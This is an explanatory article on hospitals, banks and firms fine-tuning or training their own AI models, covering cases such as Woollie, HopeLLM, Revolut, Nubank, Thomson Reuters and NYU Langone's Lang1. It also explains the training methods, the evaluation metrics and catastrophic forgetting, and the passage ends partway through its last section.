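# Fine-tuning AI models inside a single institution: hospitals, cancer centres, banks and investment firms

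## What does it mean for a hospital or bank to fine-tune its own AI model?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Companies such as OpenAI and Google build language models from enormous amounts of text, and those models can answer questions on almost any subject. A hospital or bank often wants a narrower model that handles its records as its own specialists would. One way to get this is to take a model that somebody else built and fine-tune it on the institution's own files.

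### From a base model to an institutional one

Suppose a cancer centre carries out tens of thousands of scans a year. After each scan, a radiologist (a doctor who interprets medical images) writes a report in ordinary prose. The centre wants a computer to sort these reports by whether the cancer has progressed, meaning that it has grown or spread. The sorting is difficult because scan reports are full of phrases such as "slightly more conspicuous, attention on follow-up", which radiologists in one hospital may write when they are worried and radiologists in another when they are not. The centre wants the computer to sort its reports as its own radiologists would.

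A language model is a very long calculation that turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and ends with a probability for each word (or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine this output, and a large model has billions of them. They start out random, so the output does too. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model text with the next word hidden, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the real word more probable. After trillions of words, the model can produce fluent prose and a good deal of medical and financial knowledge, though nobody entered any facts by hand.

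The cancer centre starts with a base model, the existing model that an institution trains further. This is usually an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. Some suppliers of closed models also sell fine-tuning as a service, but the changed weights stay on the supplier's computers. A general model is one that an institution uses as the supplier released it, without training it further.

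To fine-tune, the centre collects a few thousand old reports and asks its radiologists to label each one with the correct answer, "progression" or "no progression". Training then runs much as before. If the model gives "progression" a probability of 0.3 on a report that the radiologists labelled as progression, the training program shifts the weights so that the probability rises for this report and for others worded like it. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning, because every input comes with the answer that the model should give. The centre could also first train the model to predict the next word in millions of its unlabelled notes (continued pretraining), or score the model's own answers and make the high-scoring ones more likely (reinforcement learning). Each method produces an institutional model, which is a model whose weights a hospital or firm has changed by training on its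 own data. Woollie, at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, is a real example. *Large language model trained on clinical oncology data predicts cancer progression* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how it performed on this same kind of report.

### How to score the sorting

Accuracy is the share of reports that the model classifies correctly. It is easy to understand but also easy to misuse. If 50 reports in 1,000 show progression, a program that labels every report "no progression" is 95 per cent accurate but misses all 50.

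Researchers therefore often prefer the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, the radiologists might label two of five reports as progression, and the model might score those two 0.9 and 0.4 and the other three 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the centre counts scores above 0.5 as progression, the model sorts three of the five reports correctly, an accuracy of 60 per cent. Lowering the cutoff to 0.35 raises accuracy to 80 per cent without changing the model, because the report scored 0.4 now counts as progression. The AUROC does not depend on the cutoff. The two progression reports and three others make six pairs, and the progression report has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

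Woollie scored 0.97 on Memorial Sloan Kettering's own reports, which means that, given one report that shows progression and one that does not, it ranks them correctly about 97 times in 100. The score measures agreement with the labels, so if the labels are wrong, a model can score very well by repeating the mistake.

### Instructions, retrieval and training from scratch

The cancer centre has cheaper options than fine-tuning and one far more expensive one.

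The centre could write better instructions for the model. Before each report, the model would receive a page explaining how the centre's radiologists use certain phrases and how small a change must be for them to ignore it. This costs almost nothing, and the centre can try it in an afternoon. It works only to the extent that the radiologists can state their rules, which experts often can't do.

In retrieval, a search program looks up relevant documents when a question is asked, such as the centre's reporting guideline and the patient's previous scan, and gives them to the model along with the new report. The model can then draw on a collection of thousands of documents, too many to fit on a page of instructions. But the search has to find the right passage, and the model has to apply it properly.

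Training from scratch means starting from random weights, without a base model. Almost no hospital can do this for ordinary language. City of Hope, a large American cancer centre, drew 8 billion words from about 6 million of its notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *City of Hope creates 1st oncology-specific large language model*. That is a huge archive for a hospital, but general models are trained on trillions of words.

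| Method | What changes | Where the institution's knowledge sits | How the institution corrects or removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better instructions | The text that goes in before each question | In a page that anyone can read | Edit or delete the sentence |
| Retrieval | The documents that the model receives | In a searchable store outside the model | Replace or delete the document |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the weights | Spread across the weights, on top of what the base model already had | Add corrected examples and train again |
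| Training from scratch | Every weight, from a random start | Spread across the weights, with nothing underneath | Repeat the whole training |

The last column matters when a radiology department changes its guideline. A centre that uses retrieval replaces one file, but a centre that fine-tuned under the old guideline has a model that still applies it, and no engineer can find a single number in the weights that holds the old rule. The same problem arises when patients withdraw their records. Deleting a report from the training file doesn't undo its effect on the weights, and the dependable remedy is to fine-tune the base model again without it.

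Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning partly reversible. It trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, which takes less computation than updating the whole model. A centre can restore its base model immediately by discarding the added weights, but it can't remove just one patient's data from them.

These methods can be combined. A fine-tuned model can also receive instructions and retrieved documents, and the best-known hospital system seems to work that way.

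### HopeLLM, and the trouble with press reports

City of Hope, a network of cancer centres with its main campus in Los Angeles, has a system called HopeLLM. It trained open-source models on oncology data and added further software on top, rather than building a language model from scratch. Simon Nazarian, City of Hope's chief digital and technology officer, described the system's development to Schell (2026) in *AI Trial Matching Comes Of Age At City Of Hope*.

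HopeLLM is mainly used to summarise patient records. A new patient may bring thousands of pages of notes, some of them scanned handwriting, which doctors used to read in the evening. HopeLLM condenses them into a summary about two pages long, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *The Outlook and Responsibility of AI in the Next Few Years*. Nazarian says this saves two to three hours per patient. HopeLLM also compares each patient's record with the entry criteria of clinical trials and shows the doctor the best matches, with a justification for each, according to CDO Magazine's *AI Governance Strategy in Action* (2026). Before a trial opens, it can also search the patient population to see whether enough people would qualify. City of Hope has assessed more than 200 trials this way. The system went live across the whole network in the last quarter of 2025, and clinicians still make the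 final decision.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from fine-tuning. City of Hope's announcement describes a platform that draws on "multiple commercial and open-source AI models". CDO Magazine calls HopeLLM an orchestration layer over internal and external systems, meaning a program that passes each job to one model or another. In a customer story, Microsoft (2025) describes the Azure OpenAI Service, which supplies OpenAI's general models, as instrumental to City of Hope's tool for summarising new patients' records. A trade case study from The Health Management Academy adds that HopeLLM builds on HopeBERT, an earlier in-house model trained on millions of oncology notes.

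HopeLLM most likely combines parts that City of Hope trained with others that it rents. If so, the hours saved are good evidence that doctors want summaries, though City of Hope's own executives reported the figure. They are weak evidence that fine-tuning helps, since a general model given the same records might save just as many.

The arrangement is clearer at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, which announced a partnership with OpenAI in July 2026. Sheba will connect its clinical protocols and policy documents to OpenAI's platform so that answers follow its own practice. PYMNTS's *Hospitals Follow Banks' Playbook for Taming Generic AI* (2026) introduces the deal by saying that a hospital needs a model that "already knows its own rules", but it also reports that OpenAI will not train its models on Sheba's data. This is retrieval, or something close to it, around a general model. Unlike a fine-tuned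 model, that model would retain nothing of Sheba if the hospital disconnected its documents.

Other projects do change the model's weights. A team at Johns Hopkins is fine-tuning a language model on structured health records (coded entries rather than prose) so that it can follow patients' trajectories. The work is part of the Cancer AI Alliance, a collaboration that sends software to each centre instead of moving the centre's data, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Launch Projects Under the Cancer AI Alliance* (2025). In finance, the investment firm Bridgewater has trained a model to read market documents as its own investors would. Morgan Stanley's DevGen.AI translates decades-old code into plain English so that developers can rewrite it in a modern programming language. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Want to Own Their AI, Not Rent It* (2026), the bank fine-tuned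 the tool on its own code and credits it with saving developers about 280,000 hours.

### The models that banks train on transactions

Banks also have records of billions of card payments and transfers, a kind of data that hospitals mostly lack, and several banks do train models on it from scratch. A base model trained on English gives the cancer centre a long head start with scan reports, which are written in English, but it helps less with lists of payments. Language models break amounts into fragments of digits, which loses their size and order, and they use many tokens (the pieces into which a model cuts its input) on field names.

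Revolut, the digital bank, has published the fullest account. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models pretrained on 24 billion events from 26 million customers in 111 countries, including payments, trades and taps in the app. The training program hides parts of a customer's history, sometimes one value and sometimes a whole event, and the model fills them in from the rest instead of predicting the next word. This needs no labels. Revolut then fine-tunes for one task at a time. For credit scoring, the label is whether the customer defaulted within twelve months, and Revolut uses LoRA, which adds only 2 to 4 per cent to the number of weights. The largest model took about two weeks to pretrain on 32 high-end processors, and a round of fine-tuning typically takes an eighth of the pretraining time.

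Ostroukhov and colleagues also tested the benefit of pretraining by training a mid-sized model of the same design on each task alone. The pretrained and fine-tuned version had an AUROC 5.0 per cent higher at predicting who would open a reminder about an abandoned credit application, a task with very few examples. Its AUROC was 1.6 per cent higher on credit scoring and 0.3 per cent higher on predicting which customers would be profitable. The base model therefore helped most where labels were scarce, as they usually are in hospitals. Nobody outside Revolut can judge how good these models are in absolute terms, because the company treats those figures as commercially sensitive.

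Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in *Your Spending Needs Attention*, report that Nubank already uses its model, nuFormer, in credit decisions for more than 100 million people. The model improved the AUROC for predicting default by 1.25 per cent over the bank's previous model, which would raise a score of 0.80 to 0.81. Braithwaite and colleagues put this at three times the gain from a typical successful upgrade.

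They also tried the approach a hospital would take, building versions of the system around open language models. All of these did slightly worse than the model trained from scratch on transactions, by 0.4 to 0.9 per cent, and the two more modern ones took 3.7 and 9 times as long to train. Much of the gap seems to arise because a payment written out as text takes up so many tokens that the language models could be given only about 24 payments per customer, compared with 81 for nuFormer. When Braithwaite and colleagues limited nuFormer to 28 payments, most of its lead disappeared.

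Canada's largest banks have also built their own models. Hemmadi (2026), in *Generative AI sucks at predictions. These new models could fix that*, reports that TD Bank built its model, Prism, because it had hundreds of separate forecasting models, each of which took up to five people about six months to develop and get approved. RBC uses its own model, ATOM, in 15 services and says a credit-limit system based on it has let the bank lend $7.5 billion more than it otherwise would have. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow, lists other transaction models at Visa and the fraud-detection firm Featurespace.

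The research firm Forrester argues in *Banks Are Building Private Models, But The Model Is Not The Moat* that few institutions have the data, staff and capital to pretrain a model, and that most will get more from fine-tuning an existing one or combining several.

### Why institutions want this, and what they then have to ask

The first motive is accuracy on local tasks. City of Hope tried commercial products before building its own and found that many struggled with cancer records that stretch over years. A small specialised model can also be cheaper to run, by five to ten times according to Oumi, a start-up that sells the means to make one. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* notes that many healthcare providers prefer small models on their own computers because patient data then need not leave the building. An institution that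 holds its own model's weights also does not depend on a supplier's prices and plans, which is part of the case that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has made for owning them.

Each of these reasons for fine-tuning can fail to hold. Forrester warns that model weights lose their value quickly as better base models appear. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (Morrison and Sushil, 2025) covers studies of matching patients to clinical trials, one of HopeLLM's main jobs. It found that GPT-4, a general model, consistently beat other models in direct comparisons, including fine-tuned ones, but cost more.

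Before it trains a model, the cancer centre needs to know how the training works, what abilities the base model may lose, and whether the result would beat a general model that it could rent the same day. If its radiologists can't explain why a phrase worries them, labels may not convey the reason, and if they disagree, someone has to choose whose reading the model will copy. The reports belong to patients, who may not have agreed to this use and whose details might be recoverable from the model's weights. Further training can also disrupt the safety behaviour that the original developer built in. When the model misclassifies a progressing cancer, the developer of the base model, the centre and the radiologist who relied on the sorting can each blame another.

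## How is the training done, and what can the model lose in the process?

Most fine-tuning projects follow the same steps. The institution chooses a base model, prepares its records, labels some of them, trains in one or more stages, and then tests and releases the result. Woollie is a good case to follow because Zhu and colleagues published most of the details. The fullest account of a bigger project comes from Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency and the legal database Westlaw. Like hospitals and banks, it had to get its specialists' work into an existing model.

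### Choosing a base model

Memorial Sloan Kettering built its model, Woollie, from Llama, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2023 with 7, 13, 33 or 65 billion weights (7B, 13B and so on). Before any training on the centre's scan reports, the 33B version of Woollie sorted 79 per cent of them correctly and the 65B version 77 per cent. The centre therefore trained only the 7B and 33B versions on its reports. The 7B version fits on a single graphics processor and runs about three times as fast as the 33B one.

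Public rankings are a poor guide to choosing a base model. Zhu and colleagues also tried Guanaco 65B, which was then near the top of the rankings for open models, and it did worse on the scan reports than Woollie 33B did before it was trained on them. Lorica (2026) found in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that firms usually test candidate models on their own work. Thomson Reuters picked Alibaba's Qwen this way. The cleaned records and labels are worth keeping because they can be reused when a new base model replaces the old one. The software company C3 AI has now repeated its training on five generations of models.

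The institution also has to decide whether to start from a model that has only been pretrained or one that its developer has already trained to follow instructions. The second kind is more useful before any fine-tuning, but it also has more abilities that fine-tuning could weaken.

### Preparing the records

Woollie was trained on "impressions", the short conclusions that radiologists write at the end of a scan report. The centre had 38,719 of them from 3,402 patients. Software replaced physicians' names with a placeholder in 2,467 impressions, and the centre also masked scan dates.

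Thomson Reuters had far more text to clean. Chen, Parker and colleagues describe in *Thomson* how the company and DatologyAI, a data-preparation firm, cut more than 19 trillion tokens to 200 billion. The two companies removed duplicates and garbled documents. They also removed text that shared 13 consecutive words with a test question, since a model can score well by recalling the answers. They had a language model rewrite some of the densest documents. In one example, it turned a court opinion on prison transfers into a short lesson that sets out the legal questions, works through them, and ends with questions and answers.

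The final mixture was roughly equal parts company documents, rewritten versions of those documents, and general material such as web pages, mathematics and computer code. The general material was meant to preserve the model's existing abilities.

### Labelling

Memorial Sloan Kettering's radiologists sorted each impression into one of five categories: progressing, stable, improving, mixed, and not stated or indeterminate. Zhu and colleagues then merged these into two, counting "mixed" as progressing and "not stated or indeterminate" as not progressing.

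Giving inconclusive reports the same label as reports of stable disease is a clinical decision, because it teaches the model to treat the two alike. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how hedged phrases such as "cannot exclude" affect the model. Those are the phrases a hospital most wants it to handle well.

Besides categories, labels for open-ended work can include rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain, and choices between two answers. Kardos-Nyheim (2026) reports in *How we built Thomson* that senior lawyers spent months writing rubrics for hard legal questions, and that other lawyers spent thousands of hours comparing pairs of answers from a model and choosing one from each.

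Before training starts, the institution sets aside some labelled examples. Woollie was trained on 80 per cent of the impressions, or about 31,000. Another 10 per cent were used for validation, which usually means comparing settings during development, and the last 10 per cent for the final test.

### Training on text and on answers

Continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both reduce the same quantity, the next-token loss:

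L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

xₜ is the token at position t, and p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gives that token after seeing all the earlier ones. Σₜ adds up the logarithms over the T positions that count. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.3, that token adds 1.20 to the sum. At 0.9 it adds 0.11, and at 1 it adds nothing.

The training program works out how a small change in each weight w would alter L, and then moves the weight in the direction that lowers it:

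w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Training becomes unstable if η is too large, and the model barely learns if it is too small. Thomson Reuters tried several learning rates in short runs before starting a long one.

Continued pretraining calculates the loss, L, over every token of an unlabelled document, while supervised fine-tuning usually calculates it over only the tokens of the answer. The model receives the scan report and the question, and the loss depends on the probability it gives to "progressing" or "not progressing". Each report therefore contributes only a few tokens to the loss.

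Memorial Sloan Kettering made Woollie by fine-tuning Llama in stages, all of them supervised. It trained the model first on general questions, conversations and worked reasoning, then on medical question sets, including PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) and questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The last stage used the centre's impressions. Memorial Sloan Kettering used no reinforcement learning and did not pretrain the model on its unlabelled notes.

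### LoRA and its rivals

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, whereas LoRA trains only a small added correction. A language model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix W that LoRA adapts, the model uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W′ is the adapted matrix. A and B are thin matrices, and training changes only these. The rank r sets how thin they are, and α is a fixed number that scales the correction.

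Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67.1 million weights. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns. Together they hold 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 weights, about 0.4 per cent as many as W. This saves a lot of memory because a typical training program stores several extra numbers for every weight it trains. B normally starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially produces the same outputs as the base model.

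The correction can respond to only 16 combinations of the input, because A reduces the 8,192 numbers that enter the matrix to 16 and B expands those 16 back out. That is often enough for learning how a department uses a few phrases, but it may be too few for absorbing a large archive.

Prefix tuning changes even less. It leaves all the weights fixed and trains a short string of artificial tokens, which the model processes ahead of the real input at every layer. These tokens work somewhat like instructions, but they are numbers learned in training rather than words a person could read.

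*Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (Zhang, Guo and Gong, 2026) compared the three methods on 2,083 emergency visits from a hospital research database. The researchers trained eight open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using 60 per cent of the cases for training and 20 per cent for testing, and repeated each run five times. The models had to assign an urgency level from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5, name suitable specialties, and suggest diagnoses. The table gives scores averaged across the eight models.

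| Method | Exact urgency level (%) | Specialties matched (%) | Diagnoses matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.1 | 56.6 | 48.0 |
| Prefix tuning | 53.2 | 62.3 | 58.8 |
| LoRA | 62.6 | 70.9 | 59.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 63.6 | 72.7 | 60.8 |

On average, LoRA gets most of the benefit of full fine-tuning, but one model with 1.5 billion weights scored 64 per cent at assigning urgency with full fine-tuning and only 53 per cent with LoRA. Zhang and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods. LoRA usually works best with a higher one, so the comparison may slightly understate its performance. Prefix tuning was erratic, and it made two of the larger models worse at assigning urgency than they were without fine-tuning.

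Zhang and colleagues recommend LoRA as the default, which seems right for a hospital with one server and a few thousand cases. Their best LoRA model assigned the exact urgency level in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model from 2025. On diagnoses, however, Sonnet scored 74 per cent and the best fine-tuned model scored 69 per cent.

Neither the LoRA models nor Sonnet was safe to use for triage without supervision. Of the 33 test patients in the most urgent category, one of the better LoRA models recognised 8 and Sonnet recognised none. Sonnet also produced the specialty labels from the recorded diagnoses, so the referral scores partly measure agreement with Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the training had damaged any other abilities.

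### Learning from scores

Supervised fine-tuning needs a correct answer to copy. For a legal memo or a market forecast there may be no single correct answer, but it may still be possible to score the attempts. Reinforcement learning uses those scores. In a popular version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times, and the training program compares each answer's score with the average for that question:

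Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here rᵢ is the score of answer i, mean(r) and sd(r) are the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the group's scores, and Aᵢ is the "advantage" of answer i.

Suppose the cancer centre asks its model to reason through one scan report four times, and only the first answer matches the radiologists' label. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives +1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the others. Training makes the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the other three less likely. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that report, so very easy and very hard cases waste computing time.

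The quantity that GRPO tries to increase is

J = average of min(ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

The formula averages over the tokens of all the answers in the group. For each token, ρ is its probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a token in a good answer earns no further credit once it has become 20 per cent more likely, so one lucky answer can't change the model too much. D measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those of a frozen earlier copy, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised.

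Thomson Reuters used a close variant of this method that computes one ρ for each whole answer and omits the penalty D. Bridgewater made its own changes to GRPO.

Obtaining the scores is the harder problem. For much of its legal work, Thomson Reuters had another language model grade each answer from 1 to 7 on four to six criteria, then combined the grades with a geometric mean. Grades of 7, 7, 7 and 1 have an ordinary average of 5.5 but a geometric mean of 4.3, so good prose does less to make up for bad advice. A model used as a judge may grade the same answer differently the second time. Chen and colleagues therefore had each candidate judge grade the same answers repeatedly, and rejected those whose grades varied so much that they obscured the real differences between answers.

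Before reinforcement learning, Thomson Reuters used direct preference optimisation (DPO). The model trains on existing pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO needs less computation than reinforcement learning because the model doesn't have to write new answers at every step.

### Testing and releasing Woollie

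On Memorial Sloan Kettering's own test reports, the original Llama 33B had an AUROC of 0.87, and the fully trained Woollie reached 0.97. The 7B model improved more, from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.94. Zhu and colleagues also tested both models on 600 impressions from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), none of which they had used in training. The 33B model scored 0.88 and the 7B model 0.89.

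The change of hospital may not fully explain Woollie's drop from 0.97 to 0.88, because the two test sets also covered different cancers. The home test covered five, including pancreatic cancer, on which Woollie scored 0.98, while the UCSF test covered only breast, lung and prostate cancer.

The test at Memorial Sloan Kettering may also have been too easy. Its patients had about 11 reports each, and Zhu and colleagues describe splitting the data by report rather than by patient. The same patient's reports could therefore have been in both the training and test sets, and follow-up reports often repeat earlier wording. At UCSF, each report came from a different patient. A fair comparison would use the same three cancers at both hospitals, with one report per patient and no patients from the training set.

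In the UCSF results, the 33B model was right 95 per cent of the time when it labelled a cancer as progressing, but its overall accuracy was only 78 per cent. It raised few false alarms, so most of its errors must have been progressing cancers that it missed. Its AUROC of 0.88 means it still ranked the reports fairly well, so a lower cutoff would have caught more of these cancers. A hospital that adopts somebody else's model should reset the cutoff using its own reports.

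Zhu and colleagues also compared Woollie with ChatGPT. The 65B version answered 81 per cent of PubMedQA questions correctly, against 72 per cent for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The comparison is now dated, and Woollie had an advantage because PubMedQA was part of its training material.

Releasing a model means freezing its weights and deciding who may use them. Memorial Sloan Kettering put the general and medical versions of Woollie online for anyone to download. It requires a legal agreement before sharing the versions trained on its patients' reports.

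### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a model on scan reports adjusts its weights to reduce its error on those reports. Many of the same weights also support its other abilities, such as French and arithmetic, and nothing in the training objective preserves them. The model can therefore lose earlier abilities as it trains on new material, which is called catastrophic forgetting. This matters a great deal if doctors will also ask the model to summarise records or answer questions, but hardly at all if it will only sort scan reports.

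Zhu and colleagues credit Woollie's staged training with preventing this. For comparison, they trained another 33B model on all the general and medical material at once. The staged model scored 0.79 on PubMedQA and the comparison model scored 0.70. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, the scores were 0.43 and 0.40.

Staging clearly helped, but this is weak evidence about forgetting. The original Llama 33B had scored 0.66 on PubMedQA, so the pooled model had also improved, just by less than the staged one. Mixing old and new material is also a standard remedy for forgetting, so it is an unlikely cause. A simpler explanation is that the staged model did its medical training last, just before the medical test. Woollie's scores on the non-medical tests did decline slightly as it was trained on more medical material, and that does look like forgetting.

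According to Lorica, Thomson Reuters began with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning, which improved the targeted tasks while other abilities got worse. This can happen even though LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, because the model runs on the sum of those weights and a learned correction. The correction applies to every input, including those that have nothing to do with law.

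Forgetting is also easy to miss. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Thomson Reuters researchers, trained seven models on legal or medical material and compared each with its original version on 28 sets of tests. After legal training, one model with 80 billion weights improved by less than 1 per cent on knowledge and on following instructions, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4 per cent. A bank that ran only the usual English tests would not discover the drop until its customers noticed it.

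Models seem to vary in which ability they lose first. Kardos-Nyheim cites a finding by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan that models mainly lose the ability to follow instructions, but the 80B model kept this ability. Safety behaviour can also erode. Thede and colleagues found no consistent link between model size and loss. The training method mattered more. Supervised fine-tuning caused the most loss, even though half of its examples were general, while DPO caused less and sometimes restored lost abilities.

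This is why Thomson Reuters dropped supervised fine-tuning as a separate stage. It also tested gentler kinds of continued pretraining, with LoRA, lower learning rates or shorter runs. Each protected the old abilities, but the model then learned correspondingly less about law. Training hard and then partly undoing the result worked better. The company averaged the weights from before and after continued pretraining:

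W_merged = (1 − m)W_before + mW_after

The number m, between 0 and 1, is the newly trained model's share of the average. After the later stages of training, models that had been trained hard and kept a modest share of the change beat the gently trained ones on both legal and general tests. Averaging two sets of billions of numbers produces a working model here because one set was trained from the other.

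The finished model, Thomson-1.0-Large, averaged 78.5 per cent on the company's tests, compared with 73.0 for the Qwen model it started from. On one demanding test of legal work, its score rose from 70.6 to 85.7. Its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Chen and colleagues call coding the only area with mild forgetting, but factual accuracy also fell in their results, from 76.2 to 73.7.

Thomson Reuters spent less than $450,000 on computing for the final training run of its model. The whole effort cost about $40 million, most of it for research, engineering and experiments that the company can reuse. Few hospitals could afford to do the same. The model handles only 5 to 10 per cent of the AI workload in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, mainly reviewing large batches of documents. Other companies' models still handle much of the rest.

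## When does an institution's own model beat the best general models?

Thomson Reuters still uses other companies' models for much of its work, as sceptics of local training would expect. General models improve every few months at no cost to the hospital or bank, so a model that took a year to build may already be behind when it goes into use. Supporters answer that some knowledge never reaches the public internet. A general model's training data includes a great deal about heart failure, but not what happened to the patients one hospital sent home last March.

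Wasi (2026), in *Position*, argues that large general models are a poor fit for medicine because mistakes there are so dangerous. Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, found that models trained on clinical notes beat general models trained with a similar amount of computing. But a hospital can rent a general model whose developer spent far more on computing than any hospital could.

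### BloombergGPT

Sceptics can cite BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights that the financial data company Bloomberg announced in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Bloomberg had trained it from scratch on about 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. The company reported that it beat open models of similar size on financial tasks and was competitive with them on general ones.

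Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues, some of them at the bank J.P. Morgan, reported in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* that GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT on most of the same public tests. On questions that require several steps of arithmetic with figures from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76 per cent right, compared with about 43 per cent for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT was better at picking out names, such as those of people and companies.

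Both models are long out of date, but the likely reason for the result still matters. BloombergGPT had little private knowledge that could help on these tests, and GPT-4 was better at reading and arithmetic. Most of BloombergGPT's financial text came from the web, and the tests used material such as news headlines and company filings, which the developer of a general model can also collect.

Firms now tend to adapt an existing model rather than train one from scratch. Thomson Reuters and Bridgewater have both done this, and Bridgewater has compared its version with the leading general models. The banks that do train from scratch, such as Revolut and Nubank, use payment records, which are not available on any website.

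### Lang1 and the five predictions

The best evidence for local training comes from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Lang1, a family of models with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion weights. NYU Langone pretrained them from scratch on 80 billion tokens of its own clinical notes, mixed with 627 billion tokens from the internet. The notes cover 11.7 million patients between 2003 and 2023.

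Training drew equally on the clinical notes and the internet text. The 1-billion-weight model trained on 314.5 billion tokens in total, which must have covered the clinical notes about twice but only a quarter of the internet text. This took about 30 days on 64 high-end processors and would cost about $180,000 at cloud prices.

NYU Langone then fine-tuned Lang1 to make five predictions from a patient's notes:

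- whether the patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge
- whether the patient will die during the stay
- how long the stay will last
- how heavy a burden of other chronic illness (comorbidity) the patient has, on a standard scale
- whether the insurer will refuse the claim.

Jiang and colleagues built the resulting benchmark, ReMedE, from 668,331 notes. Nobody had to label the notes by hand, because the hospital's systems record readmissions, deaths and insurance denials. This gave 362,259 labelled notes for training the readmission model, and even the smallest task, insurance denial, had 41,842.

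The tests also resemble real use, because the test notes are later than the notes used for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning notes date from before June 2021 for four of the tasks and run to early 2022 for insurance denial, while the test notes all come from 2024. With a random split, the model could have learned from patients treated in the same weeks as the test patients, which is impossible when a hospital predicts the future. Some patients appear in both periods, as they may in Woollie's test at Memorial Sloan Kettering, but when Jiang and colleagues removed them, the scores barely changed.

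The table shows the average AUROC across the five tasks, written as a percentage.

| Model | Weights | Training on NYU Langone's labels | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1 | 1 billion | One task at a time | 85.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | One task at a time | about 83 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | LoRA | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | None | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | All five tasks together | about 72 |
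| GPT-4o | Not published | None | 59.5 |

Without fine-tuning, every model did badly on four of the five tasks. The first version of Jiang and colleagues' paper (2025) reports scores from 36.6 to 71.7 per cent on these tasks, where a score below 50 means that the model ranked patients worse than chance. On the fifth task, predicting death in hospital, scores reached 94.2 per cent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the signs of approaching death in a patient's notes resemble those in published case reports, which general models have read. There is no similar literature from which a model could learn which claims an insurer will refuse, and on that task the fine-tuned Lang1 scored 23.66 points higher than the best model without fine-tuning.

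In the paper's first version, Lang1 leads the fine-tuned 70-billion-weight model by 3.64 to 6.75 points, depending on the task. Based on the averages in the newer version, the lead is 4.7 points. Some of this lead may come from the training method, since the large model received only LoRA fine-tuning, while NYU Langone adjusted all of Lang1's weights. The small Llama, also fully fine-tuned, beat the large model too.

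Lang1 appears to lead that small Llama by only two or three points when both are trained separately for each task. The 2026 version of the paper gives the fine-tuned Llama an average of 72.4 per cent, almost 13 points behind Lang1. But that figure seems to come from a Llama trained on all five tasks together, whereas Lang1's comes from separate training for each task. The first version also lists scores for a Llama trained separately, which average about 83 per cent. Lang1's advantage is much greater if a hospital wants one model for all five tasks, because training on them together lowers Lang1's average by only 0.4 points.

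### What the clinical notes contributed

Pretraining on clinical notes did not improve these predictions by itself. With more pretraining text, Lang1 got steadily better at answering questions about a passage it was given, but its scores on the five hospital tasks stayed close to chance. General training in following instructions didn't help either.

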